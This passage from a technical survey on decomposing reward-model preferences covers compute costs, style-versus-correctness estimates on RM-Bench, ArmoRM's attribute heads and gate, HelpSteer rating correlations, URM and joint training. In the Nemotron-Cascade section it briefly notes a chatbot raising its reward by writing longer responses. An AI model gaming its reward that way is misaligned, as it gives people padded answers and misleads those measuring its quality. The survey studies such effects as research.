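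The V2 models built on Qwen3 and on Llama were trained on the same preference pairs, so if they weigh an attribute differently, the base model is the likely cause. Malik and colleagues' models share a base model but were trained on different data, so the data is the likely cause of differences between them. A finding that holds for ArmoRM, Skywork v0.2 and URM is less informative, because it may depend on one set of ratings and one family of language models.

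## Why small models are used and what they lose

Released reward models share so many base models and so much data that a researcher who wants independent evidence often has to train new ones. Few groups can afford to do this unless the models are small. Small models also take less compute to analyze. However, they are less accurate, and most of the loss occurs when a response's style and substance favor opposite judgments.

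### What it costs to run, store and retrain

The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB of memory at 16 bits each. In *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, Nadaf (2026) ran Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM on a single 80 GB graphics card. A 70-billion-parameter model won't fit on one such card because its weights alone need 140 GB. Training needs more memory because the usual optimiser keeps about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and running averages, which is about 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model and 10 GB for one with 0.6 billion.

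Researchers who work with a frozen backbone can avoid most of this cost. They run each response through the model once, save the last hidden state $h$, and never need the backbone again. An 8-billion-parameter Llama has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so 100,000 preference pairs require

$$100{,}000 \times 2 \text{ responses} \times 4{,}096 \text{ numbers} \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.64 \text{ GB}$$

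which fits in a laptop's memory. Saving only the difference between the two hidden states halves this and is enough to fit a Bradley–Terry head, though not to predict ratings of single responses. Saving much more gets expensive quickly. The last token's state after each of the 32 layers takes 52 GB, and the states of every token in 500-token responses take 819 GB for a single layer.

Computation is a bigger obstacle to using large models than storage. A 70-billion-parameter Llama has hidden states only twice as long as those of the 8-billion-parameter version, but a model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token it reads. At 40% of an A100 card's nominal speed, reading those 200,000 responses at 500 tokens each would take about 16 minutes for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and three and a half hours for one with 8 billion. A 70-billion-parameter model would need 31 hours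 of A100 time at the same speed, split across several cards.

Fitting a head afterwards is a small regression. Let $H$ hold one saved hidden state per row and $A$ one attribute's ratings per column. Ridge regression, which discourages large weights through a constant $\lambda$, gives all the attribute heads at once:

$$W = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top A$$

Most of the computation goes into the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in brackets, which doesn't depend on the attributes, so adding a twentieth attribute to nineteen others takes almost no extra computation. This also makes it practical to fit weights for individual people, as Eldagla and colleagues do. With 4,096 weights each, a thousand people would need about 4 million weights, equal to 0.05% of the backbone's parameter count. These reductions in computation last only while the backbone stays frozen, because any change to its weights makes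 the stored states obsolete.

Some questions can only be answered by retraining the whole model. For example, the base-model comparison by Ahrabian and colleagues took 800 training runs if they tried all ten learning rates with every model and objective, and it stopped at the largest model their cluster could train. Liu and colleagues (2025) limited the Skywork-V2 series to 8 billion parameters because of cost, though they expected larger base models to do better. Retraining with different random seeds is just as useful. If ten copies differ only in the initial values of the head and the order of the data, the spread in an attribute's weight across them shows how much that weight varies by chance, which can't be measured from a single released model.

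### One number to explain

A reward model is easier to analyze than a chatbot of the same size because it has only one output to explain. With a chatbot, a researcher would first have to choose which of tens of thousands of possible next tokens to explain. Each layer of a Llama model adds two vectors to the hidden state, one from an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and one from a feed-forward component, which processes each token separately. The final state $h$ is the sum of these vectors and the initial embedding. Since the reward is $w \cdot h + b$, Nadaf can take the dot product of $w$ with each vector and split the score of a 32-layer model into 65 contributions plus $b$.

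Just before the head, the model rescales the hidden state by a factor that depends on the whole state, so the contributions add up exactly only if this factor is fixed at its actual value. ArmoRM has 19 attribute directions with prompt-dependent weights instead of a single $w$, and Nadaf substitutes their average. More importantly, the contributions don't identify causes. When Nadaf swapped components' outputs between chosen and rejected responses, the components with the largest contributions were not generally the ones whose replacement changed the reward most.

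Small models also save the most time on causal tests. Computing all the contributions took Nadaf about 10 seconds per preference pair, while swapping all 64 components took about 30 minutes. For a thousand pairs, the contributions would take under three hours and the swaps about three weeks. Much of the 30 minutes is probably software overhead, since an 8-billion-parameter model can process a response in well under a second. Even with better software, every swap requires another run of the model.

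### What small models confuse

The seven main models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series share their training data and recipe, so they are a good test of how size affects performance. On the style benchmark RM-Bench, the Qwen3 models' easy score rises only from 90.3 to 91.9 between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, while the hard score rises from 54.8 to 70.1.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) produces these scores by writing each correct and each incorrect response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has the richer style in three of them (easy), the same style in three (normal) and the plainer style in three (hard). A model that rewarded only style would score 100% on easy pairs, about 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones.

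They illustrate the problem with three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat, scored by URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The correct one, which mentions quantum superposition, gets 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes it wrong and lowers the score to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raises it to 4.66. The correct word is therefore worth 0.01 and the extra clause 0.19. (A fourth response, correct and with the extra clause, would be needed to measure their interaction.)

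A decomposition depends on distinguishing correctness from presentation. In easy pairs, the two go together, so a high score could come from either. In hard pairs, the more correct response is the one with worse presentation.

| Skywork-Reward-V2 model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style relative to substance (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 | 0.74 |
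| Qwen3-4B | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 0.30 |

The last column comes from a rough calculation on the scores that Liu and colleagues (2025) report. Suppose correctness gives a response an average lead of $q$, richer style gives it an average lead of $s$, and the two add. The correct response then leads by $q+s$ in easy pairs, $q$ in normal pairs and $q-s$ in hard pairs. If the leads follow a logistic distribution across pairs, an accuracy of $p$ corresponds to an average lead of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For Qwen3-0.6B this gives $q+s = 2.23$ and $q-s = 0.19$, so $q = 1.21$ and $s = 1.02$. For Qwen3-8B, $q$ is 1.64 and $s$ is 0.79.

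The smallest model's hard score of 54.8 is close to chance, but the model still recognises a correct answer fairly often. The incorrect answer's presentation nearly cancels that advantage. The calculation predicts all seven normal scores to within 2 points, but it pools four kinds of task, so it can't show that the effects of style and substance add together within any one prompt.

Training data matters at least as much as size. At 8 billion parameters, the Llama model beats the Qwen3 model by 16.4 points on hard pairs, slightly more than the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B scores only 47.8 on hard pairs, below Qwen3-0.6B. A researcher who wants a reward model that separates style from substance would do better to choose a small model trained on good data than a large one trained on worse data.

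Liu and colleagues' scores on RewardBench 2 show that small models lose more on some attributes than on others. From Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-8B, safety rises from 84.4 to 94.0 and mathematics from 71.6 to 77.0, but factuality rises from 58.2 to 79.8 and ties from 34.0 to 72.9. The smallest model's low ties score means that it often ranks a wrong answer above a right one or gives equally good answers quite different scores. This complicates decomposition, because anyone decomposing its scores would have to attribute those differences to something.

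*CodeScaler* (2026) introduces a series of reward models for code that also shows diminishing returns from size. The models' overall RM-Bench scores are 78.8 at 1.7 billion parameters, 82.9 at 4 billion and 84.1 at 8 billion.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 72 billion parameters, using Qwen2.5 models of three sizes (1.5, 7 and 72 billion) trained on 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums. The answer with more net votes counted as the preferred one. On held-out forum data, the models' predictions depended less on length and formatting as model size and training data increased. People's votes also favoured longer and more heavily formatted answers, but less strongly than the models' predictions did. Some reliance on style therefore matches human preferences, but small models rely on it too much.

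The training curves suggest that this happens because length is an easy rule to learn. Very early in training, the models picked the winner 82% of the time when it was the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. After that, accuracy stayed roughly level on pairs with a longer winner and climbed slowly on pairs with a shorter winner, as the models spent most of the training learning the exceptions.

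Wang, Lin and colleagues also found that more training did not help the 1.5-billion-parameter model on any test with objectively right answers, while the largest model improved on all of them. On tests of subjective preference, the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models performed about equally well until the researchers controlled for style. A small model may therefore be a better stand-in for a large one on matters of taste than on correctness. But small size doesn't rule out judging correctness, since Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model, with different data and a newer base model, does much better than chance on mathematics.

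Exaggerated style preferences also matter when developers train a chatbot against the reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters by using each to train the same 7-billion-parameter chatbot. The chatbot tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses when trained with the smallest reward model, but its response length was much more stable with the largest.

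### Below one billion parameters

Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, trained models of 150 and 400 million parameters from ModernBERT, a text encoder that reads in both directions. These are the models' RewardBench accuracies, with those of two others for comparison:

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three 150M specialists | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Three 400M specialists | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
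| One 400M generalist | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa, 400M | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The 400-million-parameter specialists match a model 175 times their size on reasoning and come close on safety. But the results aren't directly comparable, as Pan acknowledges. The small models process both responses together and pick the better one by filling in a missing word, whereas an ordinary reward model scores each response alone.

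That design also makes them poorly suited to decomposition. They don't score each response separately, so they have no single vector $w$ to project onto. Pan tried a conventional classification head and got worse results. Using a separate network for each domain also makes it impossible to study how safety and reasoning affect each other within one model. The generalist, trained on all the data, scored 10.8 points lower overall than the specialists of the same size, and averaging the specialists' weights did not produce a model that was good at everything. Both results could reflect interference, which may be more severe in a small network, but Pan did not run the larger-scale comparison that would show this.

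Small models do better on narrow tasks. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model to judge how well a tutor responds to a student's mistake. Some of the training examples paired a reply with a version that a language model had improved or worsened in one named respect, such as clarity or step-by-step guidance. The trained model's judgments matched human preferences 74% of the time, more often than those of larger general-purpose reward models. Training is important at this size because small language models often do worse than random guessing when researchers only prompt them to act as judges, as *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) reports.

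### Do findings carry over to larger models?

No published test appears to decompose a small reward model's preferences and then check whether the same decomposition holds in a larger one. Nadaf proposes a study across model sizes but has not run it. He predicts that in larger models, named concepts will align more closely with $w$, and a component's contribution will be an even poorer indicator of its causal effect. If he is right, measurements from small models won't apply unchanged to larger ones.

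The nearest evidence on whether findings from small models hold for larger ones is indirect. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applies one explanation method to Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B and to larger models built on Llama 3 and Mistral, which shows that the method can be reused, but the models differ in base and training data as well as size. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares the one-word answers that language models favour when asked to name the greatest thing ever. Compared with Gemma 2 at 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 3B leans most towards "Freedom" and away from "Love". This relative preference persists across a thirteenfold change in Gemma's size, but the paper infers it from the language models' word probabilities and does not decompose a reward model's score. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), however, finds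 that reward models of similar size rank single-word answers more alike, as do those with the same base model or developer. Size may therefore change what a model prefers, though these three factors tend to occur together.

Small models are useful for screening because they take little compute to run. A researcher can test for hundreds of possible effects in a 0.6-billion-parameter model, repeat the promising ones with new seeds, and check the few that survive in a large model. This approach tolerates the small model's errors because the final check is expected to catch false findings, but that check will miss effects that the small model was too weak to show.

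The opposing view is that a small reward model makes errors of its own, so findings from it may not hold for larger models or for people. By the estimate above, using Qwen3-0.6B to measure the weight of style relative to correctness would overstate that weight in Qwen3-8B by about 75%. Measurements of interactions are at greater risk of error. Suppose a small model detects an error in a short answer but misses the same error in a long, well-formatted one. Its scores will show an apparent interaction between correctness and length, with correctness mattering less in long answers, even though the people whose choices trained it may care about correctness equally in both.

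The available results support using small models to find the direction of an effect, but not to estimate its size, especially where correctness is involved. To test this directly, a researcher could score the same edited responses with all four Qwen3 models in the Skywork-V2 series and see which effects keep their sign and relative size. Raw score differences would not work for this test because they are not comparable across models, as *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) warns. In Nadaf's measurements, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses was 4.5 to 9.4 points for Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM.

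## Decomposition with labelled attributes

The most direct way to decompose a preference is to have people or a strong language model rate each response on attributes such as correctness, safety and verbosity. A reward model then learns to predict these ratings and combines its predictions into one score. Anyone can inspect the predicted attributes and their weights, but the ratings are often correlated, so it is hard to show that a prediction measures the attribute it is named after.

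### ArmoRM's nineteen heads

The best-known model of this kind is ArmoRM, which Nadaf still used as one of two test models in 2026. Its frozen backbone is an 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model called FsfairX, and the linear layer that Wang, Xiong and colleagues fitted to it has 19 outputs, one for each rated objective:

| Source of ratings | Rated responses | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
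| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Safe or unsafe |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability (all of code) |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Prometheus score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
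| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | Score from a judge model |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | Adds to UltraFeedback's instruction following |

HelpSteer and BeaverTails, the two sources with human labels, supply only 11% of the responses. Some objectives, such as UltraFeedback's overall score, rate the response as a whole, so a large weight on one of them explains little.

The researchers rescaled all ratings to lie between 0 and 1. They kept similar objectives apart, such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, because human annotators had applied one set of rubrics and GPT-4 another. Let $s_k = w_k \cdot h$ be the score from head $k$ and $a_k$ the rating. Training minimises

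$$\sum_{(x,y)} \ \sum_{k \text{ rated for } (x,y)} (s_k - a_k)^2$$

Most responses have ratings only for the attributes in their own dataset, and the loss skips the others. Because the backbone is frozen, training amounts to 19 separate linear regressions with about 78,000 weights in total, which the researchers ran on an ordinary processor. Training one head therefore can't affect another.

The safety labels and human correctness ratings come from separate sources, and no response in the training data has both. The labels therefore contain no information about how safety and correctness affect each other. If the two heads' scores are correlated on new responses, the correlation comes from the backbone or from how each head extrapolates beyond the responses it was fitted to.

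### Taking out verbosity

To remove the scores' correlation with verbosity, Wang, Xiong and colleagues replaced each one with

$$s'_k = s_k - \lambda_k s_{\text{verbosity}}$$

and chose $\lambda_k$ so that $s'_k$ has zero correlation with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback. For the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the required value is

$$\lambda_k = \text{corr}(s_k, s_{\text{verbosity}}) \times \frac{\text{SD}(s_k)}{\text{SD}(s_{\text{verbosity}})}$$

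If the correlation is 0.6 and the two scores have the same variance, $\lambda_k$ is 0.6. An answer that gains 0.10 in both helpfulness and verbosity keeps a helpfulness gain of 0.04. The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which requires finding $\lambda_k$ numerically, but the idea is the same.

A correlation of zero on UltraFeedback may not hold on other data, or for every kind of prompt within UltraFeedback. The correction also treats any association with verbosity as bias. Some longer answers are more helpful because they cover more, and the subtraction removes that part of the association too.

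The correction also does not deal with style in general. Applying the rough calculation used earlier for the Skywork-V2 models to ArmoRM's RM-Bench accuracies gives a style effect 0.72 times the substance effect, close to the figure for Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

To turn 19 scores into one, ArmoRM uses a small gating network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. It reads the backbone's hidden state at the last token of the prompt and returns 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. The reward is

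$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, s'_k(x,y)$$

where $g_k(x)$ is the weight of objective $k$ for prompt $x$. The researchers trained only this network, on about a million preference pairs from ten datasets. They used the Bradley–Terry loss with the reward difference multiplied by a learned number $\beta$, which starts at 100 because responses often differ by only a few hundredths. At that starting value, a lead of 0.02 means an 88% chance of being chosen.

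Suppose there are only two objectives, helpfulness and safety. One prompt asks how many grams of an oxidiser to mix with a given amount of fuel, and another sets the same multiplication as a homework exercise. Answer A works through the multiplication and gives the result. Answer B explains the method and tells the reader to check the figure with a teacher before using it. The gate gives helpfulness 0.2 and safety 0.8 on the chemistry prompt, and 0.9 and 0.1 on the maths prompt. Answers C and D fill in the other combinations of scores:

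| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward, chemistry | Reward, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

B beats A by 0.32 on the chemistry prompt and loses by 0.31 on the maths prompt, although neither answer's attribute scores have changed. (A real safety head also reads the prompt and would probably mark A down less for homework. Keeping the scores fixed isolates the effect of the gate.)

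This is context dependence without attribute interaction. The interaction contrast is $0.90 - 0.50 - 0.82 + 0.42 = 0$ on the chemistry prompt and $0.90 - 0.85 - 0.54 + 0.49 = 0$ on the maths prompt. It would be zero for any weights, because the gate does not take the response as input.

But the backbone may already have built an interaction into one of the scores. For example, raters might consider an unsafe answer unhelpful even if it is complete. The helpfulness head could then give 0.9 to a complete, safe answer, 0.5 to an incomplete, safe one, and 0.4 to any unsafe answer. Completeness and safety would then interact within the helpfulness score, with a contrast of $0.9 - 0.4 - 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.4$. On the maths prompt, the gate passes nine tenths of this contrast to the reward. So although ArmoRM is additive in its heads' scores, it may not be additive in the properties of the text.

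The gate can't give any objective a negative weight. If a child asks for a simple explanation, the gate can reduce the weight on complexity to zero but can't reward simplicity directly. Verbosity can still lower a response's score, because the correction subtracts it from the other scores.

### Reading the weights

A large weight doesn't mean that an objective decided the comparison. On the chemistry prompt, safety has a weight of 0.8, but if both answers were equally safe it would contribute nothing to the difference between them. The contribution of objective $k$ to A's lead over B is

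$$g_k(x)\,[s'_k(x,A) - s'_k(x,B)]$$

For the original two answers, that is $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$ from helpfulness and $0.8 \times (-0.5) = -0.40$ from safety.

*Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested this distinction on a similar model with 20 linear heads, a gate and a frozen 3-billion-parameter backbone. The heads learned from preference pairs rather than ratings, so the researchers had to work out what each one did from examples. A head preferred the same response as the whole model 78% of the time when they picked the examples with the largest gate weights, and 93% of the time when they picked those with the largest contributions. Part of that rise is automatic, since a large contribution pulls the total towards the response the head prefers. Under either method, removing the head reversed the model's choice in only about 8% of the examples, so the other heads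 could usually produce the same choice without it.

ArmoRM's own demonstration gives a reason not to take its labels literally. In a blog post introducing the model, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) use a prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful" and report the three largest coefficients after the verbosity correction: 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback's instruction following. The prompt has nothing to do with code, and the code-complexity head was fitted only to answers to programming tasks. Nobody has shown what that head measures in a list of adjectives. The gate was trained to rank preference pairs correctly, so it can give a large weight to any head that helps with that, whatever the head's label.

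ArmoRM as a whole was more accurate than the Bradley–Terry model it started from, scoring 89.0 compared with 83.6 on a version of RewardBench that adds older test sets at half weight. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on Chat Hard and from 86.4% to 97.3% on Reasoning, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on Chat. However, the new heads and the gate were also trained on a lot of extra data, including 80,000 pairs of worked mathematical solutions. Wang, Xiong and colleagues don't report results for a version with fixed weights, or for an ordinary reward head trained on the same pairs, so the improvement can't be credited to the attributes or the gate alone.

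### How much the human ratings overlap

Wang, Dong and colleagues created the *HelpSteer* dataset (2023) to record what made one response more helpful than another, so that models would be less likely to learn that longer is better. Their follow-up, *HelpSteer2* (2024), argues that a model trained explicitly to predict verbosity can distinguish it from overall quality.

Training a separate verbosity head doesn't guarantee that the helpfulness score is independent of length. Both heads take the same hidden state as input, so the helpfulness head can use length if it helps to predict the helpfulness ratings. ArmoRM has a verbosity head and still needed a correction for verbosity.

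How serious this is depends on how closely the ratings themselves are related. Wang, Dong and colleagues report each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in both datasets, and how well annotators agreed in the second (1 would be perfect agreement):

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Annotator agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
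| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

A correlation of 0.94 means that a straight-line prediction from helpfulness accounts for 89% of the variation in correctness. A "correctness" head could predict helpfulness perfectly, without using factual accuracy at all, and its output would still have a correlation of 0.94 with the correctness ratings. The remaining variation has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points on the scale from 0 to 4. Some of it is noise, because rounding the mean of three whole-number ratings can shift it by a third of a point. Good predictions of the correctness ratings are therefore weak evidence that a head has isolated correctness.

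Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that correctness matters more in HelpSteer2 because nearly all the responses are coherent, so factual accuracy determines how helpful they are. This is plausible, but the same annotators rated all five attributes, so a good general impression of a response may also have raised its ratings for both correctness and helpfulness. Separating the two explanations would require many responses that are correct but useless, or appealing but wrong, and different people to rate each attribute.

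The correlations also depend on which responses people rated. The researchers interpret the fall for verbosity, from 0.26 to 0.06, as a sign that annotators were less influenced by length, but the responses were also three times as long on average and came from several models instead of one. Coherence varies little in HelpSteer2, where its mean is 3.64 out of 4, and that alone would weaken its correlation with other attributes. A head fitted to one dataset learns that dataset's associations and applies them to other data.

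Better ratings make better reward models. With the same 70-billion-parameter base model and settings, a five-attribute regression model scored 66.1 on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer and 88.8 when trained on HelpSteer2, which has fewer responses. The two datasets also have different prompts and responses, so annotation quality may not explain the whole gap. RewardBench measures how well a model ranks responses overall, and a model could score well even if its correctness and helpfulness heads were nearly identical.

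### URM: a mean and a spread for each attribute

Each of ArmoRM's heads outputs a single score, which doesn't show whether raters would agree about a response. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) had each attribute head output a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\tau_k$, which define a normal distribution of possible ratings. The reward is a weighted sum of the attribute scores, with weights fixed in advance or set by a gate. They started from an already trained reward model, either Skywork or FsfairX, and trained it on HelpSteer2 for one epoch. Unlike ArmoRM's developers, they updated the backbone as well as the heads.

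They tried two losses. Maximum likelihood fits the means and spreads that make the actual ratings most probable, and treats the attributes as independent. This assumes that, given the response, the model's errors about correctness and helpfulness are unrelated. That could be true even if the two means always rise together, so the correlation of 0.94 doesn't refute it by itself. But if an annotator's general impression affects both ratings, the errors will be related, and the model will underestimate the total uncertainty. For two attributes with a standard deviation of 0.5 each, the variance of their sum is 0.5 if the errors are independent, but 0.9 if they have a correlation of 0.8.

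The other loss draws a random score from each distribution and penalises its squared distance from the rating $a_k$. These are the RewardBench results:

| Version | Starting from Skywork | Starting from FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Before attribute training | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Ordinary attribute heads | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Mean and spread, maximum likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |
| Mean and spread, squared error | 92.9 | 89.9 |

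With FsfairX as the starting model, most of the gain comes simply from training on the attribute ratings. The best version built on Skywork, whose training data already included HelpSteer2, gains only 0.4 points.

The squared-error version does best in both columns, but its spreads are the hardest to interpret. Averaged over the random draws, its loss for one attribute is

$$(\mu_k - a_k)^2 + \tau_k^2$$

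which is smallest when $\tau_k$ is zero, however much raters disagree. Random draws may still improve the ranking, as noise in training often does. Maximum likelihood, by contrast, rewards a spread that matches the model's actual errors. Even then the spread isn't a direct measure of disagreement between people, because HelpSteer2's ratings average the annotators before the model sees them.

Attribute training seems to have made the Skywork model rely less on style. *AdaJudge* lists RM-Bench accuracies of 89.0% on easy pairs and 46.6% on hard ones for the Skywork model, and 84.0% and 53.0% for the URM model of the same size. By the same rough calculation as before, the effect of style relative to substance falls from 1.14 to 0.87. This result is useful for decomposition because the difference is not visible in the overall averages, which are almost equal at 70.1% and 70.0%.

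### Training both kinds of head together

Attribute ratings are expensive to collect and preference pairs are plentiful, so it would help if the pairs could make up for a shortage of ratings. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes SMORM, a design with two linear heads on one trainable backbone. One head outputs a single score and learns from preference pairs through the Bradley–Terry loss. The other outputs a score for each attribute and learns from ratings through squared error. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, and the pairs and ratings can come from different prompts and responses.

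Its first theorem relates the average attribute score to the single score. The main assumption, which the paper describes as positive correlation, concerns the average difference in hidden state between chosen and rejected responses. Write $\bar{d}$ for that difference and $w_k$ for the weights of attribute head $k$ once it has fitted the ratings as well as it can. The theorem requires

$$\sum_k w_k \cdot \bar{d} \ \ge\ 0$$

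In words, when we add up the attribute scores, chosen responses must on average do at least as well as rejected ones. If so, and if the hidden states are bounded and vary in every direction, then for every response

$$\text{average attribute score} \ \ge\ c \times \text{single score} - \varepsilon$$

where $c$ is zero or positive and $\varepsilon$ is some fixed slack. A response with a high single score can't have an arbitrarily low average attribute score.

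The assumption is reasonable for attributes such as helpfulness and correctness, where more is usually better. But the conclusion is weak if $\varepsilon$ is large, and the paper overstates it by claiming that the single score can guide how the attribute heads rank two responses. With $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, single scores of 2 and 1 guarantee attribute averages of at least 0 and −0.5, but the actual averages could be 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the order. The theorem also covers only the average, so honesty could fall while verbosity rises.

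According to a second theorem, joint training gives both heads a lower expected squared error than separate training, given enough data. Both datasets carry information about the backbone's parameters, so using both gives a more precise estimate of them. The theorem assumes that one setting of the backbone is ideal for both tasks. This excludes cases where preference pairs and attribute ratings require different hidden states, so that training on one could worsen performance on the other.

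In the experiments, at least, the heads mostly helped each other. The table compares attribute heads trained alone with jointly trained ones, using the plain average of the attribute scores as the reward:

| Base model | Preference pairs and ratings | RewardBench, alone → joint | RM-Bench, alone → joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback | 50.6 → 63.6 | 50.2 → 55.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 | 55.8 → 65.4 | 51.8 → 54.1 |
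| Mistral 7B | 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback | 76.3 → 80.7 | 57.2 → 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 | 66.0 → 79.9 | 52.0 → 64.4 |

The single-score head also improved. On Gemma 2B, its RewardBench average rose from 68.2 to 72.8 in the larger data setting and from 64.2 to 71.0 in the smaller one. However, with Mistral in the larger data setting, the attribute heads' accuracy on Chat Hard fell from 65.1% to 61.0%.

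When the researchers trained chatbots against these models, the single-score head alone worked about as well as the average of both kinds of head. So the attribute ratings probably help by changing the shared hidden states, and developers can discard the attribute heads after training.

An 8-billion-parameter version with a gate like ArmoRM's scored 90.4 on RewardBench, the same as ArmoRM. The paper presents this as matching a model trained on 15.9 times as much data. But the new model's preference pairs were the Skywork collection, most of which ArmoRM had labelled, so it may have needed less data partly because it was learning from ArmoRM's judgments.

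Joint training could even make preferences harder to decompose. It pulls the attribute heads towards scoring general quality, which improves their rankings but may make the heads harder to tell apart. The reported tests rank responses by the average attribute score, so they can't show whether the correctness head became better at detecting errors in particular.

### Measured features instead of ratings

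Some attributes don't need a rater, because a program can compute them from the text. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (April 2026) adds four such features to ten language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They are the response's length, a toxicity score, an indicator of refusal, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. The models learn from Anthropic's HH-RLHF pairs through a small set of added weights. With $f$ for the four features, the reward is

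$$r = w \cdot h + \phi \cdot f + \text{products of } h \text{ and } f$$

The first term is the ordinary reward head, $\phi$ gives each feature a fixed weight, and the products let a feature's weight vary with the hidden state. These are the percentages of test pairs that each model ordered correctly:

| Model | Parameters | Text only | With features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70M | 60 | 68 |
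| DeBERTa-v3-base | 86M | 66 | 74 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, trained on inference tasks | 86M | 68 | 76 |
| BGE-large | 335M | 63 | 70 |
| E5-large | 335M | 67 | 75 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa-v3-large | 435M | 72 | 83 |
| GPT-2-large, helpfulness | 774M | 64 | 71 |
| GPT-2-large, harmlessness | 774M | 62 | 69 |
| OpenAssistant Pythia | 6.9B | 69 | 78 |
| Starling-RM | 7B | 70 | 79 |

Adding the features improves every model by 7 to 11 points, and a 435-million-parameter text encoder does best with or without them. All four features are computed from text the models already read, so the gains suggest that the models don't extract this information well by themselves. The gain from length is a little surprising, because chosen responses in this dataset average only 16 characters more than rejected ones, out of more than 900.

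The paper attributes much of the improvement to interactions among the features, but its experiments don't show this. Adding one feature at a time to the best model raises accuracy by 3 points for length, 6 for toxicity, 2 for refusal and 5 for similarity. These gains sum to 16 points, but adding all four features together raises accuracy by only 11. If the features strengthened one another, the combined gain might exceed the sum. The smaller gain is consistent with overlap, perhaps because refusals are rarely toxic, although accuracy also gets harder to raise as it climbs. A direct test would be to retrain without the product terms, which the paper's comparison of features doesn't include. Even then, the product terms would mix context dependence with attribute interaction, because $h$ encodes both the prompt and the response.

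Computed features avoid one problem with ratings, since a length feature measures only length, but their weights still don't give the whole effect of an attribute. The hidden state also carries information about toxicity, so the toxicity weight in $\phi$ captures only what the text model missed or got wrong. A better text model could bring that weight close to zero without changing how sensitive the reward is to toxic language.

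## Decomposition without labels: directions and sparse features

A model trained on attribute ratings can only score the attributes its developers listed. Other researchers look for the components of a preference in ordinary preference pairs or in the model's hidden states. Preference pairs alone don't determine a unique set of components, as the algebra from Eldagla and colleagues showed, so every method needs an extra requirement. Principal component analysis requires the components to be at right angles to one another, while sparse methods require that only a few be active in any one response. Both produce numbered components, and researchers then have to work out what each one means.

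### Principal components as reward heads

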